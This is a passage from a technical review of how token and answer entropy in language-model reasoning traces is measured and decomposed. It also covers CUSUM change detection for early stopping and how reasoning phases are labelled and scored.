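In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, on problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. They computed the entropy at more than a million tokens and found that it was below 0.01 nats at 50.64% of them and above 0.672 nats at 20%. They also averaged the entropy for each distinct token that occurred more than 100 times. "Wait", "however", "thus" and "because" had some of the highest averages, along with words that introduce an assumption, such as "suppose". Word endings, code fragments and pieces of formulas had the lowest, because the preceding text largely determines them. The researchers called the high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" because, in their view, the reasoning can branch there.

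*Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger count. It covers 45.9 million tokens, sorted by entropy, from three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its traces). The lowest 60% of tokens contributed almost nothing to the total entropy. The most frequent words in the top 20% were mainly transition words, so Guan and colleagues use average entropy as a "soft count" of them.

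Neither result shows that connectives supply most of the entropy. Guan and colleagues' word display includes only tokens that are complete English words, which excludes numbers and symbols. Wang, Yu and colleagues ranked tokens by average entropy, which doesn't show how many high-entropy positions each token fills.

*Shorthand for Thought* (Zhao, Land and colleagues, 2026) found lower uncertainty in recurring phrases such as "let us verify", which it treats as structural, than in the surrounding text. In 10,000 traces from another open model, QwQ-32B, tokens that continue a stock phrase averaged 0.71 nats of entropy, compared with 0.88 for tokens outside such phrases. This can be reconciled with both earlier results if the uncertainty comes at the start of a phrase. "Let" may be hard to predict, but "reconsider" is much easier to predict once the model has written "Let me".

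### Three choices in one number

*What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (Papamichalis and Ruane, 2026) separates these kinds of uncertainty exactly. It starts with a list of "scaffold" tokens (connectives, punctuation and formatting) and treats all other tokens as content. The next-token distribution then combines three choices: whether to write a scaffold token, which scaffold token to write if so, and which content token to write if not. Before sentence 5 of the counting trace, for example, the model might split its probability between "Wait" and "But", or between either of these and going straight to "I counted 15 twice".

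Let $s$ be the total probability of all scaffold tokens. $H^S$ is the entropy among scaffold tokens alone, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to one, and $H^C$ is the same for content tokens. A scaffold token $v$ has probability $s\,p^S(v)$, so its surprisal is $-\ln s - \ln p^S(v)$. For a content token it is $-\ln(1-s) - \ln p^C(v)$. Averaging over the whole vocabulary gives

$$H = H_b(s) + s\,H^S + (1-s)\,H^C,$$

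$$H_b(s) = -s\ln s-(1-s)\ln(1-s).$$

The first term is the uncertainty about whether to write a scaffold token. It is zero when $s$ is 0 or 1 and peaks at 0.69 nats when $s$ is 0.5. The identity is standard and holds for any word list.

Suppose position A has a content entropy of 0.08 nats, $s = 0.5$ and $H^S = 1.5$, while position B has a content entropy of 1.34 nats, $s = 0.02$ and $H^S = 0.5$. The content entropies come from an example by Papamichalis and Ruane, and the other values are illustrative.

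| Position | Whether: $H_b(s)$ | Which connective: $s\,H^S$ | What content: $(1-s)\,H^C$ | Total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 1.48 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1.31 | 1.42 |

A has higher total entropy ($H$) than B, although its content is nearly decided and almost all its uncertainty is about connectives. At B, the model will almost certainly write content and has several plausible options. Content entropy ($H^C$) is 1.26 nats higher at B, but the remaining entropy ($H - H^C$) is 1.32 nats higher at A (1.40 versus 0.08), which slightly more than offsets the difference.

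Such reversals are common in real traces. Papamichalis and Ruane had a distilled R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters solve school-level word problems from GSM8K. In 15.5% of random pairs of positions, the position with higher total entropy had lower content entropy. Only 57% of the positions in the top 20% by total entropy were also in the top 20% by content entropy.

### How much comes from connectives and formatting

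Papamichalis and Ruane measured thirteen models with at most 3 billion parameters on GSM8K and on MATH-500, which has harder competition problems. The models wrote their own solutions in some runs, and in others they read reference solutions while the researchers recorded the models' predictions at each token. A position counts as scaffold-driven if the first two terms of the identity add up to more than the third.

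| Model and text | Mean entropy (nats) | Share: whether | Share: which connective | Share: what content | Scaffold-driven share of the top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, reading GSM8K | 1.86 | 10.9% | 9.7% | 79.4% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, reading GSM8K | 0.49 | 18.8% | 7.7% | 73.5% | 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, reading GSM8K | 0.71 | 18.1% | 14.7% | 67.2% | 27.6% |
| Distilled R1 1.5B, reading GSM8K | 0.79 | 19.4% | 20.9% | 59.7% | 41.4% |
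| Distilled R1 1.5B, writing on GSM8K | 0.56 | 20.3% | 17.5% | 62.2% | 34.6% |
| Distilled R1 1.5B, writing on MATH-500 | 0.45 | 19.4% | 19.3% | 61.2% | 38.7% |

In the table's last column, connectives and formatting account for 0 to 3% of the top-entropy positions in the older GPT-2 and Pythia models. Their share is 19 to 24% in general, code and instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models that read reference solutions, and 26 to 41% in models with mathematical training or distillation. The three Qwen2.5 and R1 models that read GSM8K share a tokenizer and read the same texts, so the rise from 20.7% to 41.4% among them is more informative than the comparison with Pythia. But they are released models that may differ in other ways. Plain Qwen2.5-1.5B also reached 35.3% when it wrote its own GSM8K solutions, so mathematical training isn't the only way to get a high share.

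Even at 41%, most of the high-entropy positions are content-driven, and content accounts for about 60% or more of the average entropy in every row. If the larger models that Guan and colleagues studied behave similarly, their soft count also includes much besides transition words.

These figures depend on which words are classed as scaffold rather than content. The main scaffold list has 71 connectives plus formatting strings and punctuation. It excludes operators such as "+" and "=", which carry out the computation, and words such as "the" and "of", which therefore count as content. A wider list adds 81 function words, including articles, prepositions and pronouns. With that list, the scaffold-driven share for Pythia-410M rises from 0.4% to 28.9%, and content's share of average entropy in the distilled model's own GSM8K solutions falls from 62% to 31%.

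The main list also includes "check", "verify" and "maybe", and a person reading the trace would use some of these words to recognise a check. The identity therefore separates two sets of vocabulary, which only partly separates style from the kind of work the model is doing.

Removing the scaffold part made entropy more useful in one test. Papamichalis and Ruane kept half the tokens of each GSM8K solution by the distilled model and asked the model to answer from those tokens. Accuracy was 19.9% when they kept the tokens with the highest total entropy and 52.2% when they kept those with the highest content entropy. A random unbroken block of the same length did better, at 61.6%. Part of the accuracy came from copying answers already stated in the text. With those statements deleted, the random block scored 40.5% and tokens selected by content surprisal scored 12.0%. The test puts entropy at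 a disadvantage because scattered tokens are hard to read, and it doesn't measure how well entropy locates the boundaries between phases.

### Do connectives steer the reasoning?

The choice of connective may affect the course of the reasoning as well as its wording. The model may go on to recheck its work if it writes "Wait", or conclude if it writes "So". The choice of connective would then be the real branching point, and position A's high rank would be justified.

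Wang, Yu and colleagues have evidence that high-entropy tokens matter. They set the sampling temperature separately for tokens with entropy above 0.672 nats and for the rest. Lowering it for the high-entropy tokens reduced AIME scores far more than lowering it for the others. They also tried reinforcement learning that updated the model only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. This matched training on all tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model and beat it by 11 points on AIME 2025 for a 32-billion-parameter one. Both experiments selected tokens by entropy, not by word, so the selected tokens included uncertain content as well as connectives.

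Papamichalis and Ruane accept the objection in principle and put a limit on how much connectives can contribute. Imagine a copy of the trace in which a blank replaces every scaffold token. The variety of possible blanked traces, measured as entropy, is

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\bigl[H_b(s_t)+(1-s_t)H^C_t\bigr]+\Lambda,$$

$$0\le\Lambda\le\sum_t\mathbb{E}\bigl[s_t H^S_t\bigr].$$

The "leakage" $\Lambda$ is the information that the identity of earlier connectives gives about the rest of the blanked trace. It is zero if what follows never depends on which connective the model chose. In that case, if the blanked trace also determines the answer, the choice among connectives adds nothing to the variety of answers, however large $H^S$ is.

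At the other extreme, suppose the model writes "So" or "But" with equal probability, then always answers 53 after "So" and 47 after "But". The answer has an entropy of 0.69 nats, all of which comes from the choice of connective.

Estimating $\Lambda$ remains an open problem, so Papamichalis and Ruane measured a simpler quantity, how much the choice of connective reveals about the first content token after it. In the distilled model this was 0.81 nats, with an uncertainty interval of 0.76 to 0.85. Any value above zero proves that $\Lambda$ is positive, so connectives affect what comes next. But grammar may account for part of the 0.81 nats, because the main list counts "me" and "the" as content, and "Let" often leads to "me" whatever the model is about to do. The figure also doesn't measure how often a connective changes the line of reasoning or the answer.

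A segmentation method therefore shouldn't discard the scaffold part of the entropy as noise, because it may contain some of the evidence for a new phase, mixed with variation in style.

### Most high-entropy tokens are not planning

Papamichalis and Ruane cite an earlier warning against treating high entropy as a sign of planning. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) identified planning tokens without using entropy. They collected short phrases from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions. Every token in a phrase from these groups, such as "let's try a different approach", counts as a planning token. This category also includes deduction and backtracking, so it is broader than planning as a phase.

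Wang, Xu and colleagues then compared these planning tokens with the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy. More than half of the planning tokens were in that group, but fewer than 10% of the tokens in the group were planning tokens, so high entropy alone doesn't reliably identify planning. The researchers suggest that many of the other tokens in the group reflect variations in phrasing or calculation that don't change the overall approach.

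Planning tokens are still associated with high entropy, since chance alone would put only 30% of them in the top 30%. Their share of that group is low because they are rare. The true share may be somewhat higher, since the definition relies on common phrases and misses plans in unusual wording.

Looking at the words as well as their entropy can reduce the false positives. *ARES* (2025), a training method for models that reason about images and text, counts a token only if its entropy is in the top 5% of its batch and it belongs to a vocabulary of reasoning words chosen by a language model.

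Low entropy is ambiguous too. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* attributes the low entropy of number tokens in mathematical traces to the small set of digits available. In the same study, six models answered from only the highest-entropy or only the lowest-entropy sentences, and neither selection was reliably better than a random one.

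### Temperature changes the text as well as the numbers

Sampling temperature controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a low temperature favours the most likely token and a high one makes the probabilities more even. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) explains that the entropy of the resulting distribution approaches zero as the temperature does, and approaches its maximum as the temperature grows. Many systems report probabilities computed at temperature 1, whatever temperature they use to pick tokens, so changing the temperature doesn't directly affect the entropy calculated from those probabilities.

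Sampling temperature also affects entropy indirectly, by changing which tokens the model writes. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) ran Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025 at temperatures from 0 to 1.2. Average entropy rose with temperature, even though they always computed it from the unadjusted distribution. At higher temperatures the model more often writes an unlikely token, and every later prediction has to continue from it. CUSUM's "before" and "after" distributions, if estimated from traces sampled at 0.6, may therefore not fit traces sampled at 1.0.

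When the reported probabilities do include the temperature, rescaling the series can't undo the change, because a new temperature can change which positions have higher entropy. Papamichalis and Ruane prove this in general. For example, suppose one position has two equally likely tokens, while another has one token with probability 0.9 and 100 tokens that share the remaining 0.1 equally. At temperature 1 their entropies are 0.69 and 0.79 nats, so the model looks less certain at the second position. At temperature 0.5 the first stays at 0.69, but the second drops to about 0.002, because the lower temperature almost eliminates its 100 unlikely tokens.

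### A second model produces a different series

When a second model rereads a trace, as in the workaround for Claude 3.7, the series describes the second model's uncertainty. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) distinguishes the entropy of the second model's predictions from its surprise at the tokens the first model wrote, measuring both on the answer tokens. The second model can have low entropy and high surprise at the same token if it gave most of the probability to a different one.

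Zhao, Land and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B over traces written by QwQ-32B. The two models' entropies correlated at 0.77 to 0.84, so they rose and fell in broadly similar places. However, Qwen3's entropy was higher both inside and outside stock phrases, and the gap between tokens inside and outside them was 0.43 nats, compared with 0.18 for QwQ. A threshold tuned on one model would therefore need resetting for the other, and stock phrases would stand out more in Qwen3's entropy series.

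Entropy peaks at more of the same positions in closely related models. Wang, Yu and colleagues measured entropy on the same responses with the base version of Qwen3-14B and its version after reinforcement learning. The two versions shared 86.67% of the positions in their top 20% by entropy. Average entropy can still differ within a model family. Papamichalis and Ruane measured an average of 0.79 nats for the distilled R1 model and 0.49 for Qwen2.5-1.5B on the same texts.

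### What reaches the segmenter

A segmenter that receives only total entropy can't distinguish which of the three choices changed it. Suppose the first token of every sentence has an entropy of 1.48 nats, like position A, and all other tokens average 0.2. With sentences of 29 tokens, the average is 0.24 nats. If the model switches to sentences of 10 tokens, the average rises by a third, to 0.33, even if the computation stays the same. With enough sentences on each side, a method such as PELT would place a change point at the switch. A model could also move from computing to checking with the same mix of digits and connectives, and the average might barely change.

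Wording and formatting can therefore affect entropy more than the phase does. Confidence also dips at reflection words and may drift slowly over the trace. An engineer with access to the full distribution could track the three terms as separate series and see whether a rise came from connectives or content. Papamichalis and Ruane tested their split on tasks such as compression, not on finding phase boundaries. The split also requires a word list, and with their main list, "check" would still be in the series for connectives.

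## Can a change detector find when the model settles on an answer?

A change detector run on answer entropy can detect that a model has settled on an answer, but usually long after it has settled. The main evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who run CUSUM while a model is writing its trace and stop the model when CUSUM signals a change. On average, this reduces token use by about a tenth and lowers accuracy by a little over one point. Their other claim, that models switch abruptly from exploring to being certain, has weaker support, because the way they average traces can create an abrupt switch that isn't in the individual traces.

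### Answer entropy in two regimes

Xu and colleagues force the model to answer after every 128 tokens and record the answer's entropy. They assume the entropies follow one distribution before a change point, in the "uncertainty region", and another after it, in the "confidence region". To estimate the two distributions, they took 100 random problems from a collection covering coding, mathematics, science and logic, and made a histogram of the entropies in each region. They repeated this for three open models. The method doesn't require further training of the models.

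In the averaged curves for Qwen3-4B, the forced answer is right less than 20% of the time before the change and more than 60% of the time after it. The models also kept writing after they had the correct answer, often for more than 30% of the trace. The position of the change, as a share of the trace, depends mainly on how hard the problem is:

| Model | Change point, easy problems | Change point, hard problems | Correlation with accuracy |
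|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 33.9% | 56.4% | −0.45 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 31.0% | 54.0% | −0.36 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.0% | 52.0% | −0.26 |

The correlations are negative, so traces with earlier change points are more often correct. Timing accounts for 7% to 20% of the variation in accuracy, based on the squared correlations. Problem difficulty probably explains part of this, since there is only one correlation per model and hard problems have both later change points and lower accuracy. The correlation could therefore be negative even if timing didn't help predict which of two attempts at the same problem was right.

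Xu and colleagues also conclude that stronger models need fewer steps to settle. In the table, Qwen3-14B settles about four percentage points earlier than the DeepSeek model, but this is measured as a share of the trace, not in steps. On the 2025 AIME problems, Qwen3-4B's traces averaged 22,613 tokens and the DeepSeek model's averaged 14,556, so a change at the same share of the trace would come thousands of tokens later for Qwen3-4B.

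### What stopping early saves

For the early-exit test, Xu and colleagues used AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. They compared CUSUM with two simpler stopping rules. DEER stops at the first answer that is confident enough, and Dynasor stops when the model keeps giving the same answer. Averaged over three models and three benchmarks, their results are as follows:

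| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per trace | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early stop | 64.34% | 13,814 | – |
| CUSUM | 63.06% | 12,413 | 10.1% |
| DEER | 59.78% | 12,558 | 9.1% |
| Dynasor | 58.70% | 12,608 | 8.7% |

The paper's headline pairs the 63.06% accuracy with an 11.1% token saving, but the 11.1% is for Qwen3-14B alone, and the token averages imply 10.1%. The headline also omits the 64.34% accuracy the models reach without interruption. In their conference slides, Xu and colleagues describe accuracy as "preserved", although it fell by 1.28 points on average. It fell in all six AIME comparisons, by 2.3 points on average, and rose slightly on GPQA for two of the three models.

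CUSUM is more accurate than Dynasor and DEER, while all three save similar numbers of tokens. One odd result inflates its lead over Dynasor, accounting for 2.3 of the 4.4 points. With the DeepSeek model, Dynasor scored 19.32% on GPQA, below the 25% expected from random guessing. This suggests that the score reflects a problem with the answers given after stopping more than the quality of the stopping rule. The comparison with DEER has no such outlier. When Xu and colleagues varied each method's settings on AIME 2025, CUSUM also gave the best trade-off between accuracy and tokens.

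Results on other tasks were mixed. On HotpotQA, where questions require combining several facts, CUSUM saved 12.3% of Qwen3-4B's tokens and lost 0.85 points. On a benchmark that asks for the output of a piece of code, it saved 9.6% and lost 4.3 points, the same loss as DEER. Interrupting the model takes time, but not enough to cancel the savings. In the timing test on AIME 2025, the average run time fell 17%, from 504 to 419 seconds, with 19% fewer tokens.

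### Why the alarm comes so late

If models settle a third to a half of the way through a trace, an ideal detector should save far more than 10%. The thresholds explain much of the difference. Xu and colleagues set $h$ to 35, 125 and 65 for the three models, after looking for values that saved the most tokens on 100 validation problems without reducing accuracy. Dividing each threshold by the average evidence per step gives the expected delay:

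| Model | Threshold $h$ | Evidence per step (nats) | Delay in steps | Delay in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 35 | 0.87 | 40 | 5,100 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 125 | 1.31 | 95 | 12,200 |
| Qwen3-14B | 65 | 1.02 | 64 | 8,200 |

Suppose Qwen3-4B settles 54% of the way through an average AIME 2025 trace, as it did on the hard calibration problems. That is about 12,200 tokens in. The alarm would come another 12,200 tokens later, after the trace had ended. The actual saving on that benchmark was 8.6%, probably from traces that settle much earlier than average.

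Avoiding false alarms under the two-regime model doesn't require such high thresholds, since even $h = 35$ would put false alarms more than $10^{15}$ steps apart. Xu and colleagues explain that they wait for the answer to stabilise because accuracy keeps rising for about 20 steps after the transition. But 20 steps is only half the shortest delay in the table and about a fifth of the longest. The need for such high thresholds suggests that answer entropy often falls before the model reaches its final answer, which the two-regime model doesn't allow for.

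At these thresholds, the alarm sounds only after entropy has been low for a long time. CUSUM can then estimate when the low stretch began, but the model has already written the extra tokens.

The alarm also goes off when the model settles on a wrong answer. On AIME 2025, the DeepSeek model's wrong traces averaged 19,210 tokens, and CUSUM cut them to an average of 15,285 without making any of them right. Among traces that would have ended correctly, 95.7% had the correct answer when CUSUM stopped them. The other 4.3% had a wrong answer at that point, which the model would have corrected later.

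### Weighting votes by how long a trace stays settled

Xu and colleagues also use the final CUSUM value to combine many attempts at one problem. The usual method, self-consistency, counts each trace's answer as one vote. They instead weight each vote by the trace's final CUSUM value, so traces in which the model never settled on an answer count for little. They sampled 64 traces per problem on AIME 2025, and the weighted vote beat the ordinary one for all three models. For Qwen3-4B, the lead grew with the number of traces and reached 3.33 points with all 64.

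AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so 3.33 points is one problem. The vote uses all 64 traces, so this result does not average over repeated draws. The consistent direction across models is better evidence than the size of the largest gap.

The weight also depends on how long a model writes after settling, because the sum keeps growing while entropy stays low. At 1.31 nats per step, a trace that continues for 100 steps after settling would get a weight of about 131, twice that of a trace that ends after 50, even if both models were equally sure of their answers. Some of the benefit may come from favouring traces that settled early, but verbosity after settling raises the weight in the same way.

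### Is the transition really abrupt?

The picture of an abrupt switch comes from an average over many traces. Before averaging, Xu and colleagues align the traces at their steepest drops in entropy and rescale the lengths and entropies. Every series that ever falls has a steepest drop, whether or not it has two regimes, so aligning the traces this way creates a steep drop in the average.

Suppose answer entropy starts at 1.0 nats and then changes by −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.2, in random order. All 120 possible orders end at 0.7 nats. The table shows three of them and the average of all 120.

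| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Trace B | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Trace C | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Average of all 120 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

Averaged by position, entropy falls in a straight line. If we instead align every trace at its steepest drop, the −0.3 move, the average is exactly 1.0 at every position before the drop and exactly 0.7 at every position after it. This is because the other four moves add up to zero and come in random order, so they cancel on average. The aligned average shows an instant transition between two flat levels, even though the individual traces wander and Trace C climbs back to 1.0 after its steepest drop.

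The jump in accuracy at the same point is somewhat better evidence, because Xu and colleagues didn't use accuracy to align the traces. It shows that entropy and correctness are related, but not that either changes abruptly, since accuracy that simply follows entropy would show the same sharp change as the aligned entropy. The measured divergence between the two regions doesn't establish an abrupt change either. If a perfectly straight decline is cut in half, every value in the first half is higher than those in the second, so the two halves have very different distributions.

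CUSUM can save tokens even if reasoning doesn't have two distinct regimes, because its sum grows whenever entropy stays low, even if entropy fell gradually. The early-exit results therefore support the stopping rule but don't confirm that reasoning has two regimes.

Individual traces are a better test because alignment can't affect them. Xu and colleagues plot six in their appendix, marking every step where the forced answer changes, and describe each as a high plateau followed by a sharp drop and a low plateau. Six examples show that the pattern exists, but not how common it is.

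The paper's own classification shows that most traces don't enter the confidence region once and stay there. It uses the sign of each step's log-likelihood ratio, which is positive when the entropy value fits the confidence region better. Only 36% of traces stayed positive after first becoming positive, while 63% turned negative again at least once and 1% never became positive.

The 63% overstates how often models change their answers, because a single contrary value counts as going back. In the earlier CUSUM example, about 16% of values fall on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two means even after a perfect, permanent change. Over 50 steps, the chance that no value does so is less than one in a thousand. Nearly every trace from that two-regime model would therefore count as oscillating.

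Some early dips are still misleading. In the oscillating group, stopping at the first confident answer, as DEER does, reduced accuracy from 55.6% to 41.0%, while CUSUM reduced it only to 54.1%. So the model often improved on the answer it would have given at the first dip. These figures are for the DeepSeek model on AIME 2025, but weighting them by group size gives an accuracy of about 62% without early stopping, compared with 41.04% in the main table for the same model and benchmark. The group shares may come from a different, easier set of traces.

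### Testing for a change in each trace

A more direct test is to fit each trace separately and check whether a change point explains it better than no change. Bigelow and colleagues did this in December 2024, before Xu and colleagues presented their work as the first use of classical change-point methods to monitor reasoning. Bigelow's Bayesian method needs finished text, so it couldn't have stopped a model while it was still generating.

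Their series tracks how far GPT-3.5's likely final answers have shifted since the start of a response. At every position, they considered up to ten possible next tokens, each with a probability of at least 5%, and sampled 30 continuations from each. A second language model extracted the final answers from these continuations. The change-point model fits a straight line with its own level and slope to each segment, so a steady drift needs no change point. This makes it a fairer test of whether the shifts are abrupt than the aligned average.

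The share of responses that passed their nine-to-one test for a change varied widely by task:

| Task | Responses with at least one change point |
|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% |
| Multiple-choice questions from many subjects | 43% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 32% |
| Multiple-choice algebra problems | 30% |
| School-level word problems | 27% |
| Writing a story with one of two given endings | 7% |
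| Tracking coin flips | 0% |

Where the test found no change, GPT-3.5 was usually confident in one outcome from the first token to the last, so it had in effect settled on that outcome before it started writing.

The changes it did find were often at places that no reader would call the start of a new phase. In one physics question, the distribution stayed uncertain until GPT-3.5 wrote the value 9.8, even though the calculation on the previous line came to 8.9. At that point the digit 9 had a probability of 54% and the digit 8 had 29%, so the answer depended on a single sampled token. In a word problem about electricity, both change points were at opening brackets. After the second one, the most likely answer depended on whether the model wrote a bracket or the word "by".

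The method used about a million tokens per response, or roughly $2 at GPT-3.5's prices, so Bigelow and colleagues analysed only about 30 questions for most tasks. Current reasoning models write much longer text than GPT-3.5 did, and running the same procedure at every token of a 20,000-token trace would cost far more.

### Reversals after apparent commitment

The two-regime model assumes that once a model settles on an answer, it stays settled. Answer entropy can't fully test this, because it doesn't depend on which answer the model favours. Suppose a model gives 53 a probability of 90% and 47 a probability of 10%, and the two probabilities later swap. The entropy is 0.33 nats both times, so if the swap happened between two measurements, the series would stay flat.

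Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) prove in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* that an entropy curve does not determine which answer is leading, and they also find this in practice. They took short traces from sixteen models on school mathematics and science questions and sampled 16 continuations every 16 tokens to see which answers each model would reach. Two models with similar entropy curves on the same question could still have different leading answers, and the correct answer could be leading in one but not the other.

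One definition of commitment, stricter than a drop in entropy, requires a single answer to reach at least 80% of the probability and stay at or above that level until the end of the trace. This rules out later reversals, so commitment can be confirmed only once the trace is finished. Differences between traces from the same model on the same benchmark accounted for about 64% of the total variance in commitment times, so an average change point of 30% or 54% is a poor guide to any one trace. Some of that variation may be sampling noise, because 16 continuations give only a rough estimate of each answer's probability. When two answers are nearly tied, the apparent leader can change by chance.

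These continuations also measure something different from the forced answers that Xu and colleagues collect. After sentence 3 of the counting trace, a model forced to answer immediately would give 53. If it could keep writing, it might often check its method and finish with 47. The model would therefore look settled at that point if judged by forced answers, but not if judged by continuations.

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, measured how the chance of a correct final answer changes along a trace. They cut each trace into 20 pieces and sampled 128 continuations from each cut. They kept only traces that ended correctly, on problems that the model sometimes got wrong. On AIME 2024, the chance of success fell by at least 30 percentage points at some stage in 18% of traces from Qwen3-32B and 41% from Qwen3-0.6B. Among four models that weren't trained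 for long reasoning, the share ranged from 5% to 40%.

Drops like these usually came from approaches that looked promising but failed. In one trace, Qwen2.5-7B tried a standard inequality that gives too loose a bound for the problem, and its chance of success fell sharply. That chance recovered when the model found a symmetry between two of the variables.

Bachmann and colleagues also report that only 15% to 45% of AIME traces were monotonic, meaning that no single step lowered the chance of success by more than 10 points. This figure is less reliable because of sampling noise. With 128 samples, a chance of success that stayed at exactly 50% would appear to fall by more than 10 points about once in every 18 steps, so a flat trace would fail the test roughly two times in three. Noise alone would almost never produce a fall of 30 points.

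Their theory gives another reason to distrust averages. They prove that the chance of success, averaged over correct traces, never falls from one token to the next. The average is therefore guaranteed to rise smoothly even if many individual traces fall and recover.

A 30-point fall doesn't necessarily mean the model reversed a commitment, since its chance of success might go from 50% to 20% without it ever having been sure. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, looked for reversals directly in a model that reasons without writing, by repeatedly passing its internal state through the same layers. They read off its preferred answer after each of 30 passes. They counted a case as backtracking if one answer led for at least three passes in a row, and a different answer later did the same and was still ahead at the end. This happened in 32% of cases.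 The abandoned answer was usually the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, and 52% of the reversals ended on the correct answer.

This result comes from one 3.5-billion-parameter model on 260 four-choice questions, and the model wrote no trace to segment. An answer could also lead for three passes without having a high probability. Still, the result shows that a model can replace the answer it favoured early on without writing words such as "Wait".

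Together, these results explain why CUSUM does better than stopping at the first sign of certainty. An early commitment may be temporary, and waiting filters out many that are. A detector that resets after each alarm, or a hidden Markov model that allows returns to earlier states, would describe traces with temporary commitments better than a single change point.

### A falling trend in token entropy is a different event

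Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Reason?*, also describe a shift from exploration to structured reasoning, and compare it to a phase transition in physics. They measured token entropy over the first 64 tokens of a response. Entropy tended to fall on tasks where step-by-step reasoning helps, while it rose or oscillated on other tasks. They use this trend to decide whether a model should answer directly or reason at length.

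Xia and colleagues' main measure of the trend is a rank correlation between entropy and position, which can't identify an abrupt transition. A straight decline over 64 tokens scores −1, while an instant switch between two flat levels halfway through scores −0.87. They also applied CUSUM and binary segmentation to these 64 tokens and compared the results with random splits, but they acknowledge that this doesn't independently establish a transition in the quality of reasoning. The comparison also can't show when a model settles on an answer, because they measured uncertainty about the next token near the start of the response.

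### One event, several kinds of work

Even a perfect detector of settling would leave most phase boundaries unmarked. Suppose it placed a single change point in the counting trace after sentence 6, when the model reaches 47. That would mark only one of the trace's five phase boundaries. The first segment would still combine planning, computing, checking, backtracking and more computing, while the second would contain only the check in sentence 7.

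Allowing several change points would help the detector find two more boundaries in this example, because answer entropy falls when the model settles on 53 just before its first check and rises again when it backtracks. But the move from planning to computing in sentence 2 wouldn't necessarily change answer entropy, because the model still has no total. In a longer problem, a model could plan, compute an intermediate value and check it while the entropy of the final answer stayed the same. Once the model had settled on an answer, entropy would be low whether it was checking the result or just writing it out neatly.

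Another obstacle is the 128-token spacing between measurements. At about 29 tokens per sentence, that is more than four sentences, so a three-sentence check can begin and end between two forced answers. Probing more often would fix this, but the series would still measure only how sure the model is of its answer.

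## How are phases labelled, and how is a segmentation scored?

Researchers need traces with known phases to test whether segments match phases. These reference labels come from people, from a language model that follows written definitions, or from phrases that recur across many traces. The sources differ in how finely they divide a trace, and most quality checks test the phase names rather than the boundary positions. The choice of score also affects the result. In the worked example below, cutting a text into even thirds scores as well as a reasonable-looking prediction on one standard measure and better on three others.

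### Labels from people and language models

In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) labelled 31 traces by hand, with two people labelling each trace independently. They treated each sentence as one unit, but split it when its clauses served different purposes. In "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check", the first clause is a calculation and the second is a plan to check it. Each unit received one of eight labels: planning, fact, reasoning, restatement, assumption, example, reflection or conclusion. Annotators disagreed most often over whether a unit was reasoning or something else, such as planning.

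Raw agreement can be misleading, because two people who label at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share that chance would produce. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which Lee, Agarwal and colleagues use, has a similar scale.

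*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) labels whole sentences as read, analyse, plan, implement, explore, verify, monitor or answer. The first seven labels adapt categories that Alan Schoenfeld, who studies mathematics education, developed from recordings of people solving problems aloud. People labelled 7,067 sentences, and GPT-5 chose the same label for 86.3% of them. Kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance (about 20% here), was 0.83. GPT-5 then labelled 410,991 sentences from 15 models. In DeepSeek-R1's output, implementing took 36% of the tokens, verifying 10% and planning 6%, so a segmentation could miss every stretch of planning and still label most tokens correctly.

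In other schemes, the language model also chooses where to cut. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos, 2026) used Llama 3.3 to divide traces and sort the pieces into six levels of thinking, from remembering to creating. *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (Yin, Shi and colleagues, 2026) took a similar approach to 3,376 traces on programming tasks, with eight actions that include designing a solution, writing code and testing it. Two people re-annotated a random sample, and their labels agreed with the models' at a kappa of 0.816.

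| Scheme | Unit | Categories | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, Agarwal and colleagues | Sentence or clause | 8 | Alpha 0.885 between people |
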